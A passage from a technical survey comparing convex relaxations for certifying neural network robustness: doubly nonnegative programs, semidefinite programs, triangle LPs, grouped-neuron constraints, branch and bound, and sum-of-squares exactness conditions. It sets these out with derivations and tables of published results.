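The earlier relaxations follow from the doubly nonnegative program by dropping constraints. If all of them use the same layer bounds, and the program writes these bounds with slacks too, the order from tightest to loosest is:

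1. the completely positive program, which is exact;
2. the doubly nonnegative program, in which every product of two nonnegative quantities is nonnegative;
3. SDPs with selected products, such as the one by Lan and colleagues, which also has chords;
4. the plain SDP with chords;
5. the plain SDP.

DeepSDP lies between the doubly nonnegative program and the plain SDP in tightness. DeepSDP and the SDP with chords each have constraints that the other lacks. Brown and colleagues prove that the product of any two slack-based inequalities holds automatically in the doubly nonnegative program, so adding these products as cuts does not tighten it.

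The chord is redundant as well. Let y be the value entering a neuron, with l < 0 < u. The products z(u − y) ≥ 0 and v(y − l) ≥ 0 become |**z**|² ≤ uz and |**v**|² ≤ −lv, where z and v on the right are the components along **e**. The perpendicular parts then have squared lengths of at most z(u − z) and v(−l − v). Since **z** · **v** = 0, the product zv is at most the product of these two lengths, so

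zv ≤ (u − z)(−l − v).

Multiplying out gives uv − lz ≤ −lu, which is the chord constraint after substituting z − v for y. The doubly nonnegative program is therefore never looser than the triangle LP.

Brown and colleagues tested the ranking on 100 random networks, each with two inputs, one hidden layer of 10 neurons and one output, and found the true optimum with an exact solver. The doubly nonnegative program was often exact, the SDP with chords and DeepSDP were sometimes exact, and the plain SDP never was. The other three relaxations had median errors orders of magnitude larger than the doubly nonnegative program's.

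They also removed one group of constraints at a time from the doubly nonnegative program. Without nonnegative products, the error ranged from 243 to 51,000 times the true value. Large errors are expected here because nothing else in the program limits the length of an input vector, so the bound is infinite in exact arithmetic whenever maximizing the objective means increasing some output. Without the squared network equations, the error ranged from 63 to 40,000 times the true value.

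From the second result they conclude that existing SDPs, which they list as lacking the squared equations, rely on layer bounds and similar additions to compensate. That is doubtful for the plain SDP, which defines v's vector as **z** − **y** instead of giving v a separate Gram vector. The network equations therefore hold for whole vectors, so the squared equations hold too. If v had its own vector, tied to the others only through components along **e**, the bound for the two-neuron network would rise from 2.414 to 4, the sum of the two outputs' upper limits. The plain SDP avoids these very large errors at least partly because of how its variables are defined.

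The doubly nonnegative program takes a lot of computation to solve. For the network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, its matrix has about 3,800 rows instead of 1,135, and its more than seven million distinct entries must all be nonnegative. The experiments do not cover networks anywhere near this size.

### Exact bounds without a rank-one solution

The completely positive program is exact regardless of its solution's rank. Brown and colleagues therefore propose calling a relaxation tight if its value is correct, a less strict condition than Zhang's requirement of a unique rank-one solution. Their example is a network with two inputs in [−1, 1] and three hidden layers, whose smallest output, −2, occurs at all four corners of the box. The task is to prove that the output never falls below −2.1. The doubly nonnegative program gave −2.0002, which is correct up to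 the solver's precision and proves the bound.

The solution was a mixture, and a numerical algorithm split its matrix into four nonnegative terms, one for each corner. Finding such a split proves that the bound is exact and also recovers the worst inputs. Failing to find one is inconclusive, because the algorithm may miss a split that exists.

### Nonconvex cuts

Ma and Sojoudi (2020), in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, keep the plain SDP and try to restore the rank condition that it drops. Let w be any weighted sum of the network's variables. A real execution has P[w²] = P[w]², but positive semidefiniteness guarantees only P[w²] ≥ P[w]². The reverse inequality, P[w²] ≤ P[w]², is not convex, so it cannot go into an SDP directly. The difference P[w²] − P[w]² is the squared length of the part of **w** perpendicular to **e**.

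Their algorithm approximates the missing constraint where the current solution violates it most.

1. Solve the SDP and form the matrix of excesses, whose entry for two variables a and b is P[ab] − P[a]P[b].
2. Take the eigenvectors of this matrix with eigenvalues above a threshold γ. Each one gives the weights of a sum w with a large excess. (The paper writes the matrix with the opposite sign, in which case it has no positive eigenvalues.)
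3. For each w, solve two further SDPs to find its lowest and highest possible values, and divide this range into equal pieces. On a piece from α to β, every execution satisfies the linear constraint P[w²] ≤ (α + β)P[w] − αβ.
4. Solve an LP that searches for one linear inequality that is valid on all the pieces but that the current solution violates. If there is one, add it to the SDP.
5. Solve the SDP again and repeat.

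In the plain SDP's solution for the two-neuron network, the perpendicular parts of x₂, z₁ and z₂ are 1, ½ and −½, and x₁ has none. The only eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is therefore a multiple of x₂ + (z₁ − z₂)/2. The effect of a division is easier to calculate for w = x₂, where P[x₂] = 0 and P[x₂²] = 1. Dividing the range of x₂ at 0 gives P[x₂²] ≤ −P[x₂] on the left piece and P[x₂²] ≤ P[x₂] on the right, and the false solution violates both. These are also the plain SDP's interval constraints for the two halves of the box. The plain SDP gives about 2.19 on either half, so no cut from this division can push the bound below that.

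Brown and colleagues therefore describe the method as equivalent to spatial branch and bound, which splits a problem into regions and bounds each one. In *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021) explicitly split the input set, solve a separate relaxation on each part, and prove that this tightens both LP and SDP relaxations. In the example, halving the range of x₂ lowers the triangle LP's bound from 3 to 2.667. The parts can be solved in parallel, whereas the cuts must be found one after another.

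Ma and Sojoudi prove that the bound stays valid and never rises from one iteration to the next. It falls strictly if the LP finds a cut and either the number of pieces tends to infinity or the objective's weights lie in the null space of the current SDP matrix. They say the null-space condition often holds for large networks, but the objective's vector then has length zero, so the bound itself is zero. In practice, strict improvement is therefore guaranteed only with infinitely many pieces.

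The same holds for their claim that the bound converges to the true maximum with infinitely many pieces and iterations and γ = 0. They present this as a direct consequence of the strict decrease, but a strictly decreasing sequence can converge to a number above the true maximum, so the proof seems to need a further step. They acknowledge that the algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

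The experiments used small classifiers trained on measurements of iris flowers, with up to 10 iterations per input.

| Hidden layers | ε | Dividing points | Certified by plain SDP | Certified with nonconvex cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 5 | 0% | 80% |
| 15 | 0.075 | 5 | 0% | 60% |
| 15 | 0.075 | 20 | 0% | 100% |

A finer division certified more of the inputs at 15 layers, as expected from the theory. The results probably come from very few inputs, since every percentage is a multiple of 20 and the paper plots bounds for five inputs per network. With 10 hidden layers, the algorithm took 143 to 166 seconds per input, and the LPs used to search for cuts took about 60% of that time.

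The comparison covers only the plain SDP and a penalty method, which certified nothing beyond what the plain SDP did. Ma and Sojoudi left out product cuts because they had proved that multiplying the ReLU inequalities adds nothing. But their proof considers only the squares vᵢ², not the products of different negative parts, which do tighten the two-neuron bound.

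## Measured comparisons on trained networks (2018–2026)

The plain SDP is tighter than the triangle LP by a growing factor on wide random networks, but looser on a single asymmetric neuron. Trained classifiers lie between these cases, so the SDP's gain on them has to be measured. For ℓ∞ perturbations, published comparisons also depend on the layer bounds, the choice of networks and the time allowed for each method.

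### The 2018 comparison

Raghunathan and colleagues tested three fully connected classifiers on the same 1,000 random images from the MNIST set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1. Two have one hidden layer of 500 neurons. Raghunathan's group had trained one of these in earlier work, with a penalty based on their first semidefinite bound, and Wong and Kolter had trained the other to minimise their LP bound. The third has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons and was trained on attacked images. None of the three was trained with the new SDP. The table gives the share of images that each method failed to certify. Its first row gives the share on which a projected gradient descent attack succeeded, and no method's share can be lower than this.

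| | Trained on a semidefinite bound | Trained on an LP bound | Trained on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Plain SDP | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Triangle LP | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Earlier semidefinite bound | 35% | 93% | – |

Each of the two older bounds works only on the network trained for it. The SDP comes within 2 to 9 points of the attack on all three networks, and even on the network trained for the LP it certifies 20 more images per thousand than the LP. The images it failed to certify also tended to be more fragile. After the attack, the true class led the closest wrong class by an average of 4.5 for certified images, but by only 1.2 for the others. Raghunathan and colleagues suggest that a stronger attack might misclassify some of these, so the SDP result may be closer to the true robustness than the table implies.

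On a four-core processor, the SDP took about 25 minutes per image and the LP about 5. At those rates, 1,000 images would take about 17 days with the SDP and about three and a half with the LP.

The test favours the SDP in several ways. In the network on which the LP certified only 3% of images, 75% of the hidden neurons switched phase for a typical input, compared with 20% in the network trained for the LP. The results in the table therefore depend on how stable each training method keeps the neurons, as well as on how tight each relaxation is.

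Both relaxations of the deepest network used the same interval arithmetic bounds, but loose layer bounds weaken the LP more than the SDP. The chord of the LP's triangle depends directly on l and u, whereas the SDP can still limit the length of a Gram vector through the layer below. In later tests by Batten and colleagues, which used tighter layer bounds and included the chord in the SDP, the SDP's lead shrank from 82 points to 26, although the two tests used different images.

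All three networks are also small and fully connected. Convolutional networks, which apply the same weights across an image, classify digits more reliably under attack, but the SDP's matrix would have been too large for them. Raghunathan and colleagues compare their results with those of Tjeng and Tedrake, who used an exact mixed-integer method in concurrent work. On the network trained on a semidefinite bound, the exact method left 30% of images uncertified, compared with 20% for the SDP. On convolutional counterparts of the other two networks, it left only 4.4% and 7.2%. In 2018, changing the network therefore helped more than changing the relaxation for someone who needed a certified digit classifier.

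### The best result for LPs that relax neurons separately

The triangle LP's failures could come from loose layer bounds or from the triangle relaxation itself. To separate the two causes, Salman and colleagues gave the LP the tightest layer bounds it can produce. They solved two triangle LPs for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, and then one for each wrong class. They ran the LPs in parallel on a cluster of 1,000 machines, and the experiments used more than 22 years of processor time.

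They also proved that the result limits a family of methods. Many fast verifiers work with a dual problem, in which a multiplier penalises any violation of the equation z = ReLU(y), where y is the value entering the neuron. Keeping the exact ReLU in this dual problem gives the same bound as first replacing it with a triangle. Once the multipliers are fixed, the function to optimise is linear in each pair (y, z), and a linear function has the same maximum over the ReLU's graph as over the graph's convex hull, the triangle.

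This argument does not apply to an SDP because its multipliers belong to the quadratic equation z(z − y) = 0. The resulting function contains products of different neurons' values, so it does not split into one linear function per neuron.

The measurements below give the share of test images left uncertified for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The exact mixed-integer solver had a limit of one hour per image.

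| Training | ε | Attack succeeded | Exact solver | Triangle LP, best layer bounds | Wong and Kolter's fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.06% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Normal | 0.05 | 53.37% | 94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| LP bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| LP bound | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

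In the first row, the fast bound and the attack are 55 points apart, and this computation lowers the uncertified share by about 10 points. The exact solver proves that at least 27 of the remaining points are due to the LP's looseness. The cause of the rest is undetermined because the solver often ran out of time on networks trained normally or on attacked images.

On networks trained for the LP, the exact solver always finished, so the true share is known. The LP bound is 0.3 to 2.8 percentage points above it for radii from 0.1 to 0.4. No relaxation could improve on the LP by more than that, so an SDP can add almost nothing on such networks.

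A second experiment measured the largest radius each method could certify on ten images from each dataset. For digit classifiers trained normally or on attacked images, the smallest radius at which the attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the largest radius the LP could certify. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the ratio was 1.5 to 2.

Salman and colleagues did not run an SDP. They name three sources of looseness that a better method could attack:

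- the LP relaxes each layer over a box, which ignores correlations between the values entering its neurons;
- errors in the bounds for early layers make the bounds for later layers worse;
- every unstable neuron adds some error, which splitting it into its two phases would remove.

They mention SDPs as a way to address the first, because an SDP accounts for interactions within a layer. They were unsure how to extend the SDP to other nonlinear operations such as max-pooling (taking the largest of several values), which their own framework covers. In general, they think methods outside the framework trade speed against accuracy and that none is strictly better.

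### A faster solver for the plain SDP

Memory was the main obstacle to testing SDPs on convolutional networks. Interior-point solvers need memory that grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons, about 10 petabytes for 10,000 activations. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) avoids storing the matrix. Verification-agnostic networks are networks that were not trained to be easier to verify.

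Their method computes upper bounds from the dual of the plain SDP.

1. Rescale every activation so that its layer bounds become −1 and 1, and write X for the list that contains the constant 1 and all N activations.
2. Multiply each constraint of the plain SDP by a nonnegative weight and add it to the objective. On every real execution, the result is at least as large as the objective. It has the form c + ½XᵀMX, where the number c and the matrix M depend on the weights.
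3. Choose nonnegative numbers κ₀, …, κ_N such that diag(κ) − M is positive semidefinite. Then XᵀMX is at most ∑κᵢXᵢ². No entry of X exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the true maximum is at most c + ½∑κᵢ.
4. If the matrix in step 3 has a smallest eigenvalue −δ below zero, add δ to every κᵢ. This makes the matrix positive semidefinite and raises the bound by ½(N + 1)δ.
5. Adjust the weights and κ by gradient steps to lower the bound.

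Every choice of weights gives a valid bound, so the algorithm can stop at any time. It uses M only through products with a vector, and each product takes about as much computation as one forward and backward pass through the network. Memory therefore grows linearly with the number of activations. On a large convolutional network, an iterative routine estimates the eigenvalue in about 0.2 seconds per step, while the reported bound uses an exact computation that takes about five minutes.

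Dathathri and colleagues prove that the best bound of this kind equals the value of the 2018 SDP. On a small sample of problems that an interior-point solver could also solve, their bounds were only slightly worse than the solver's, so for those networks the remaining gap comes mostly from the relaxation rather than from incomplete optimisation.

Step 4 suggests why optimisation could matter more in larger networks. With 10,000 activations, an eigenvalue of −0.001 raises the bound by 5, which is more than the true class's average lead of 4.5 on certified images in the 2018 experiment.

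### Results of the faster solver

The first test reused the three networks from 2018, with 500 images and tighter layer bounds from CROWN, a fast bound propagation method that came before α-CROWN. The SDP certified 85.2%, 80.2% and 91.0% of images, and attacks showed that at most 86.4%, 81.2% and 93.4% could be certified. In 2018, the SDP certified 80%, 80% and 82%.

Dathathri and colleagues attribute the improvement to CROWN's layer bounds. That is plausible for the network with three hidden layers, where the share rose by 9 points. The result of 91.0% matches the 91% that Batten and colleagues reached with the chord, which supports the conclusion that better layer bounds, not the chord, made most of the difference there.

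Interval arithmetic is already exact for the single hidden layer of the network trained on a semidefinite bound, so layer bounds cannot explain the rise from 80% to 85.2% on that network. The triangle LP's share on the same network also rose, from 3% in 2018 to 39.5%, which is close to the share Batten and colleagues measured.

One possible cause is the range of pixel values. The 2018 formulas let an attacker lower a black pixel to −0.1, a value no valid image contains. A verifier that excludes such values halves the interval of every black pixel, and digit images are mostly black. Narrower intervals would help both relaxations, but the LP more, because its chord depends directly on the interval widths. Different test images may also explain part of the difference. If the LP's share of 3% is an outlier, the SDP's lead on this network falls from 77 points to about 46, which is still large.

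Two more networks come from the study by Salman and colleagues. They allow the fairest comparison because the LP uses the tightest layer bounds it can compute, while the SDP uses looser ones from CROWN. The table shows the share of inputs each method certified.

| | Trained on attacked images, ε = 0.1 | Trained normally, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit from attack | 84.0% | 46.6% |
| Plain SDP, CROWN layer bounds | 79.2% | 28.0% |
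| Exact solver, one-hour limit | 65.6% | 6.0% |
| Triangle LP, best layer bounds | 38.4% | 2.1% |

The table of Dathathri and colleagues lists 34.4% as the share the exact solver certified on the first network. In the original measurements, 34.4% is the uncertified share, so the table above uses 65.6%. This correction reduces the SDP's lead over the exact solver from 45 points to 14.

The SDP leads the LP by 41 and 26 points. The layer bounds favour the LP, so they cannot explain this lead, and the sampling error from using 500 images is only about two points. The difference must come from how the SDP's matrix couples neurons. This is the clearest evidence that the SDP's theoretical advantage carries over to trained networks.

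The main results are for convolutional networks, where the SDP had not been usable before. CNN-A has about 10,000 activations and CNN-B about 20,000. The suffix Adv means the network was trained on attacked images, and Mix means it was trained on both clean and attacked images. The two networks whose names end in 4 are separately trained versions. The radius is 0.1 for digits and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

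| Network | Data | Upper limit from attack | Plain SDP | Triangle LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | Digits | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | CIFAR-10 | 55.6% | 47.8% | 26.8% |
| CNN-A-Mix | CIFAR-10 | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | CIFAR-10 | 62.0% | 46.0% | 20.4% |
| CNN-B-Adv | CIFAR-10 | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

The SDP's certified accuracy is at least 20 points higher than the LP's in every row. However, the gap between the SDP's certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack is about 8 to 13 points on the smaller CIFAR-10 networks and 16 to 31 points on the larger ones. Dathathri and colleagues report that this gap kept growing with network size in preliminary tests, and conclude that either the relaxation or the optimisation has to improve before the method can scale further. The eigenvalue penalty and the accumulation of errors over layers would both produce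 this pattern, and the experiments do not distinguish between them.

The method took up to 15 minutes per problem on a graphics processor for the fully connected networks and up to 3 hours for the convolutional ones, though it finished most problems sooner. If each wrong class counts as a separate problem, one image can take up to 27 hours on a convolutional network, at 3 hours for each of the nine wrong classes.

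An experiment by Dathathri and colleagues shows an advantage of the SDP that is unrelated to coupling. They verified a decoder, a network that turns a short list of numbers (a code) into an image. They wanted to prove that small ℓ∞ changes to the code never push the squared distance between the output and the original image above a threshold. The SDP includes this quadratic objective directly because its matrix has entries for products, while an LP must first replace it with a linear one.

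The SDP verified half of the test cases at a radius about 50 times as large as interval arithmetic could. The factor would probably be smaller against a triangle LP, because interval arithmetic is the weakest of the usual methods. For small changes to the code, the SDP's result stayed close to the limit set by an attack, which is better evidence of tightness.

### Linear constraints on groups of neurons

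The LP in these comparisons relaxes one neuron at a time. Linear programs can also include constraints that couple neurons. Singh and colleagues' 2019 method, known as kPoly or k-ReLU, does this for small groups. The two-neuron network whose neurons take inputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ shows how such a constraint arises.

The inputs y₁ and y₂ to the two neurons again fill the diamond |y₁| + |y₂| ≤ 2. The lines y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 0 cut it into four triangles, and both ReLUs are linear on each triangle. The convex hull of all possible (y₁, y₂, z₁, z₂) is therefore the convex hull of the points (y₁, y₂, z₁, z₂) at the triangles' corners.

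| y₁ | y₂ | z₁ | z₂ | 2z₁ + 2z₂ − y₁ − y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The last column is at most 2 at every corner, so it is at most 2 throughout the hull. Adding this one inequality, the joint constraint of Singh and colleagues, lowers the LP's bound to the true maximum of 2 without a matrix variable.

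The verifier can derive this constraint only if it has the diamond bound on (y₁, y₂). If it has only the separate bounds that y₁ and y₂ each lie in [−2, 2], it must also allow the corner (2, 2) of the square, where the outputs sum to 4. Every triangle chord is then already part of the hull, so grouping the two neurons does not tighten the relaxation.

Finding the exact convex hull for a group of k neurons requires a computation in 2k dimensions, and its running time rises steeply with k. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) made this step faster, which allowed it to use many more groups.

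1. Choose overlapping groups of neurons in a layer, typically of three to five neurons. A layer of 200 neurons has about 1.3 million groups of three, so the method takes only a selection.
2. For each group, compute limits on every sum of the values entering the neurons, with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. That gives 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities, or 26 for three neurons. For two neurons, they include the sides of the diamond.
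3. Split this region along the planes where a neuron switches phase, bound the outputs on each piece, and build an approximate convex hull of all the pieces. The approximation takes polynomial time and still contains every real execution.
4. Add the resulting inequalities for all groups to the LP.

Müller and colleagues report that this method handles up to 100 times as many groups as the earlier approach and runs up to ten times as fast as earlier convex relaxations. On ReLU networks, it verified up to 14% more images than previous methods. It also analysed an autonomous driving network with more than 100,000 neurons, five times the size of the largest network in the SDP experiments, within a few minutes. These are the best results across a range of networks, and the driving network was tested on a different task, bounding a numerical output.

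Constraints on small groups of neurons cannot replace the matrix constraint in every network. In the random networks of Proposition 1, pick any k neurons. Set each input to the sign of the sum of its k weights into these neurons, or to 0 if the sum is zero. All k neurons then receive about the same positive value, and negating the input makes them all output 0. The midpoint of these two executions has input 0 and positive outputs, and every convex relaxation of the group must allow it.

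When there are many inputs, these outputs are about half of what the triangle relaxation allows at x = 0 if k is 2 or 3, and about three eighths if k is 4 or 5. The outputs are roughly the same for every neuron, so all groups can take these values at once, no matter how many overlap. Groups of up to five neurons therefore cannot lower the LP's bound below about three eighths of the triangle relaxation's bound of md/2.

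| | m = d = 100 | m = d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on the SDP's value | 1,400 | 1,400,000 |
| Least value for an LP with groups of up to five (approximate) | 1,900 | 18,800,000 |
| Triangle LP's value | 5,400 | 50,400,000 |

Groups could recover most of the difference between the LP and the SDP at a width of 100, but at a width of 10,000 the LP would remain at least 13 times as loose. Trained networks have more structure than random ones, so the calculation does not predict how many images either method certifies. In tests by Batten and colleagues, which predate PRIMA, an SDP with the chord beat the best joint linear constraints on networks with five hidden layers but lost to them on networks with eight.

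### Branch and bound

Linear methods can also remove the error at unstable neurons by splitting them. Branch and bound picks an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one where its input is at least 0 and one where it is at most 0. In both, the neuron is linear and needs no relaxation. The method bounds each subproblem, discards those whose bound proves the property, and splits the others again. Given enough time, it decides every case, because a subproblem with no unstable neurons is an ordinary LP.

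In the two-neuron network, splitting the first neuron leaves the bound at 3. The bound is 2 when the neuron is off, but when it is on, the point x₁ = x₂ = 1 still gives z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1. Splitting the second neuron in the on branch gives a bound of 2 in both parts, so three subproblems yield the exact answer. The plain SDP gives 2.414 from a single, harder problem. An SDP can also branch, but halving the range of x₂ in this network lowers its bound only to 2.19.

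The difficulty is to bound the subproblems quickly. LP solvers can include the condition that a neuron is on or off, but they are slow. Fast bound propagation could not fully use that condition, which can make its bounds on a subproblem too loose. Suppose the objective is

x₁ + x₂ − 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = −|x₁ + x₂|,

with a true maximum of 0. In the subproblem where the neuron is off, the objective becomes x₁ + x₂. Over the whole input box this reaches 2, although x₁ + x₂ is never positive in this subproblem. Adding −β(x₁ + x₂) with β ≥ 0 keeps the bound valid, because the added term is not negative there, and β = 1 brings the bound down to 0.

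*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) attaches such a parameter β to every split and optimises all of them together with the parameters of the linear bounds. The method runs entirely on graphics processors, which can process many subproblems in parallel. Wang and colleagues report that it is up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with LP solvers and that fewer problems time out. If the search is stopped early, the method becomes an ordinary relaxation with a valid bound. The verifier built on it, α,β-CROWN, won VNN-COMP 2021, a competition for neural network verifiers.

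The speed figure compares two linear methods, so it doesn't show how the method ranks against an SDP, but it does affect what counts as a fair comparison. In 2019 and 2020, the exact solver, given an hour per image, certified fewer images than the SDP on fully connected networks. A method that examines subproblems a thousand times faster can explore about ten more levels of splitting in the same time, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Splitting can finish the proof when a small perturbation leaves few neurons unstable, but ten more levels make little difference when a large perturbation leaves thousands.

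### The position in 2026

In 2026, Chiu and colleagues described bound propagation as highly effective against ℓ∞ perturbations and identified Euclidean perturbations as the open problem. They say that methods based on linear relaxations scale to networks with millions of neurons, whereas SDP solvers need too much computation above about 10,000 neurons, even on modern hardware. An SDP method was run on convolutional networks with 20,000 activations in 2020, but it took up to three hours per problem and gave its loosest results on them.

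Chiu and colleagues point out a second drawback of SDPs, which is that they take too much computation to use for the layer bounds. SDPs for deep networks depend heavily on these bounds, but a verifier has to get them from a faster and usually looser method. Bound propagation avoids this mismatch because it computes the layer bounds and the final bound in the same way.

Branch and bound and cutting planes can tighten linear bounds considerably at small radii, but as the radius grows, the number of unstable neurons rises quickly and the linear relaxations become looser. Linear methods therefore do better at the ℓ∞ radii common in image tests, while at larger radii the SDP is tighter but slower. Chiu and colleagues describe joint constraints on groups of neurons as an attempt to reduce the looseness of linear relaxations.

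Their own method adds constraints derived from an SDP to bound propagation. They prove a version for ℓ∞ perturbations, in which each input has its own multiplier, as in the dual of the plain SDP. The penalty in the bound then depends on the sum of all these multipliers, whereas in the Euclidean version it depends only on the largest. Their experiments cover only Euclidean perturbations, so they do not show how the ℓ∞ version compares with α,β-CROWN.

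## Exactness conditions based on which neurons share inputs (2025–2026)

Azuma, Kim and Yamashita looked for conditions that guarantee exactness and that a verifier can check from the weights and the input set alone. In April 2025 they studied DeepSDP, the relaxation of Fazlyab and colleagues, on networks with one hidden layer. They gave conditions for a rank-one solution in three cases:

- a single neuron;
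- a layer whose input set is an ellipsoid;
- a layer whose input set is a box and whose weight matrix is diagonal, so that every neuron has one input of its own.

Unlike Zhang, they bound the largest output over a given input set, as a verifier does, and the rank-one solution need not be unique.

### The two-stage argument

Their proofs split the SDP into an inner stage, which finds the best output vectors for fixed input vectors, and an outer stage, which chooses the input vectors. If the outer stage has a solution on the line through **e**, the SDP has a rank-one solution.

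For a single neuron with input y between l and u and objective z, the largest output of the inner stage in the sphere limit is (**y** · **e** + |**y**|)/2. The outer stage maximises this over a ball with centre ½(l + u)**e** and radius ½(u − l). If the midpoint ½(l + u) is nonnegative, the highest point of the ball, u**e**, is also the farthest from the origin. Both terms are largest there, so the SDP is exact, which gives the 2025 condition l ≥ −u. If the midpoint is negative, the farthest point is the lowest one, l**e**, so no single point maximises both terms. The SDP is still exact down to l = −3u, by the earlier boundary formula for one neuron.

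An ellipsoid is the set of inputs x with (x − x̂)ᵀQ⁻¹(x − x̂) ≤ 1, where x̂ is the centre and Q is positive definite. For one neuron with weights w and bias b, the SDP again confines **y** to a ball, with centre (w · x̂ + b)**e** and radius √(wᵀQw), so the neuron behaves exactly as it does on an interval.

With several neurons, the ellipsoid couples them even if they share no inputs. A linear change of inputs turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius ρ, and the two-stage argument then shows that three properties are sufficient for exactness:

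- no output weight cᵢ is negative;
- the value μᵢ that enters each neuron at the centre of the ball is nonnegative;
- no two rows of the weight matrix W form an obtuse angle.

To see why, write wᵢ for row i of W and **uᵢ** for the direction in which **yᵢ** moves away from μᵢ**e**. The weighted total of these movements is at most

ρ · √(∑ cᵢcₖ (wᵢ · wₖ)(**uᵢ** · **uₖ**)),

where the sum runs over all pairs i and k. No term has a negative factor wᵢ · wₖ, so the sum is largest when all the directions agree. The SDP's value is then ∑cᵢμᵢ + ρ‖Wᵀc‖, and the network reaches it by moving from the centre in the direction Wᵀc.

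An ellipsoidal input set does not by itself make the SDP exact. One counterexample uses three unit vectors w at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees, with two neurons for each vector, whose weights are w and −w. The network's output is the sum of |w · x| over the three vectors. Its maximum on the unit disc is 2, while the SDP bound is 3/√2 ≈ 2.121 and the triangle LP bound is 3.

### Where exactness is an advantage over the LP

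When the weight matrix is diagonal and the input set is a box, the SDP is exact if every neuron with a positive output weight meets the one-neuron condition. This does not make the SDP tighter than the triangle LP, which is always exact for such networks when the objective contains only the hidden outputs.

When the inputs fill an ellipsoid, an exact SDP can give a much tighter bound than the triangle LP. Suppose the inputs fill the unit ball around zero, and m neurons have orthonormal weight vectors, no biases and output weights of 1. The true maximum of the output and the SDP bound are both √m, while the triangle LP gives (m + √m)/2 even with the ball among its constraints. For 100 neurons, the SDP bound is 10 and the LP bound is 55.

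### Sum-of-squares certificates

In July 2026, Azuma and colleagues extended the box case to networks in which some neurons share inputs. Their relaxation is a level above the plain SDP in a hierarchy based on sums of squares. To prove that an objective never exceeds γ, a verifier writes the difference between γ and the objective as a sum of three kinds of terms:

- squares of polynomials;
- constraints of the form g ≥ 0, multiplied by sums of squares;
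- equations such as z(z − x) = 0, multiplied by arbitrary polynomials.

None of these terms is negative on a real execution, so the bound is valid. An SDP can search for such an expression, called a certificate, because a polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when a positive semidefinite matrix represents it. The terms can have degree at most twice the order of the relaxation. At order 1, the multipliers are constants, and if the interval constraints are written in quadratic form, the relaxation is the dual of the plain SDP. At order 2, a square of a linear function can multiply a linear constraint.

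The neuron with interval [−1, 3] and objective z − 0.75x shows what this adds. The true maximum is 0.75, but the plain SDP gives 0.875. With v = z − x for the negative part, four times the gap between 0.75 and the objective is 3 − z − 3v. Because zv = 0,

3 − z − 3v = (1 − v)²(3 − x) + 2(1 − v)²v + 3v²(x + 1).

Every term on the right is a square times a nonnegative quantity, so order 2 proves the exact bound. The inequality 3 − z − 3v ≥ 0 is the neuron's chord multiplied by 4, so order 2 recovers the chord that the plain SDP lacks.

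With n variables, the order-2 relaxation needs a matrix with (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 rows. For 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons, this is 826,255 rows, compared with 1,285 for the plain SDP. To avoid such a large matrix, Azuma and colleagues use a separate, small certificate for each group of connected neurons.

### The input-sharing graph

The groups come from a graph with one vertex for each unstable neuron. An edge joins two neurons if at least one input has a nonzero weight in both. If no neuron has more than one edge, the graph is a matching, and the problem splits into independent problems with one or two unstable neurons each.

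In a pair, an input is shared if both neurons use it and private if only one does. The edge between them is a regular rank-one edge if it meets two requirements:

- *Shared rank at most one.* Restricted to the shared inputs, the weight vectors of the two neurons are multiples of one vector. The shared inputs therefore affect the pair only through one weighted sum, t.
- *Regularity.* Whatever values the shared inputs take, each neuron's private inputs can still make the value entering it negative or positive.

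The 2026 theorem states that the order-2 relaxation is exact if the graph is a matching, every edge is a regular rank-one edge, and every isolated neuron meets one of the 2025 conditions. The theorem also allows inputs to appear in a pair's part of the objective only through t and the two private sums that enter the neurons.

Once t is fixed, the two neurons depend on separate private inputs, so the convex hull of their possible values is a product of two triangles. With t scaled to run from −1 to 1, Azuma and colleagues prove that the hull over all t is the convex hull of the products at t = −1 and t = 1. This holds because, for an intermediate t, a point on the flat part of a neuron's graph is a weighted average of points on the flat parts at the two ends, and the same is true of the rising part. Regularity ensures that both parts exist at both ends.

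Without regularity, the best t can lie between the endpoints of its range. For example, t/2 − ReLU(t) equals −|t|/2, which has its maximum at t = 0.

The hull of the pair therefore consists of two one-neuron hulls that share t. Every valid linear inequality for the pair is then a nonnegative combination of inequalities that each involve one neuron and t, so certifying these one-neuron inequalities at order 2 is enough to certify the pair.

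The same result also gives an exact LP, because Azuma and colleagues write the hull with linear constraints and a few extra variables. A linear objective is largest at a corner, so a verifier can skip the LP solver and compare values at the three corners of each neuron's triangle at t = −1 and t = 1, which is 12 values per pair. The theorem thus guarantees that a semidefinite relaxation is exact on problems that a very small LP already solves.

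### The four-neuron example

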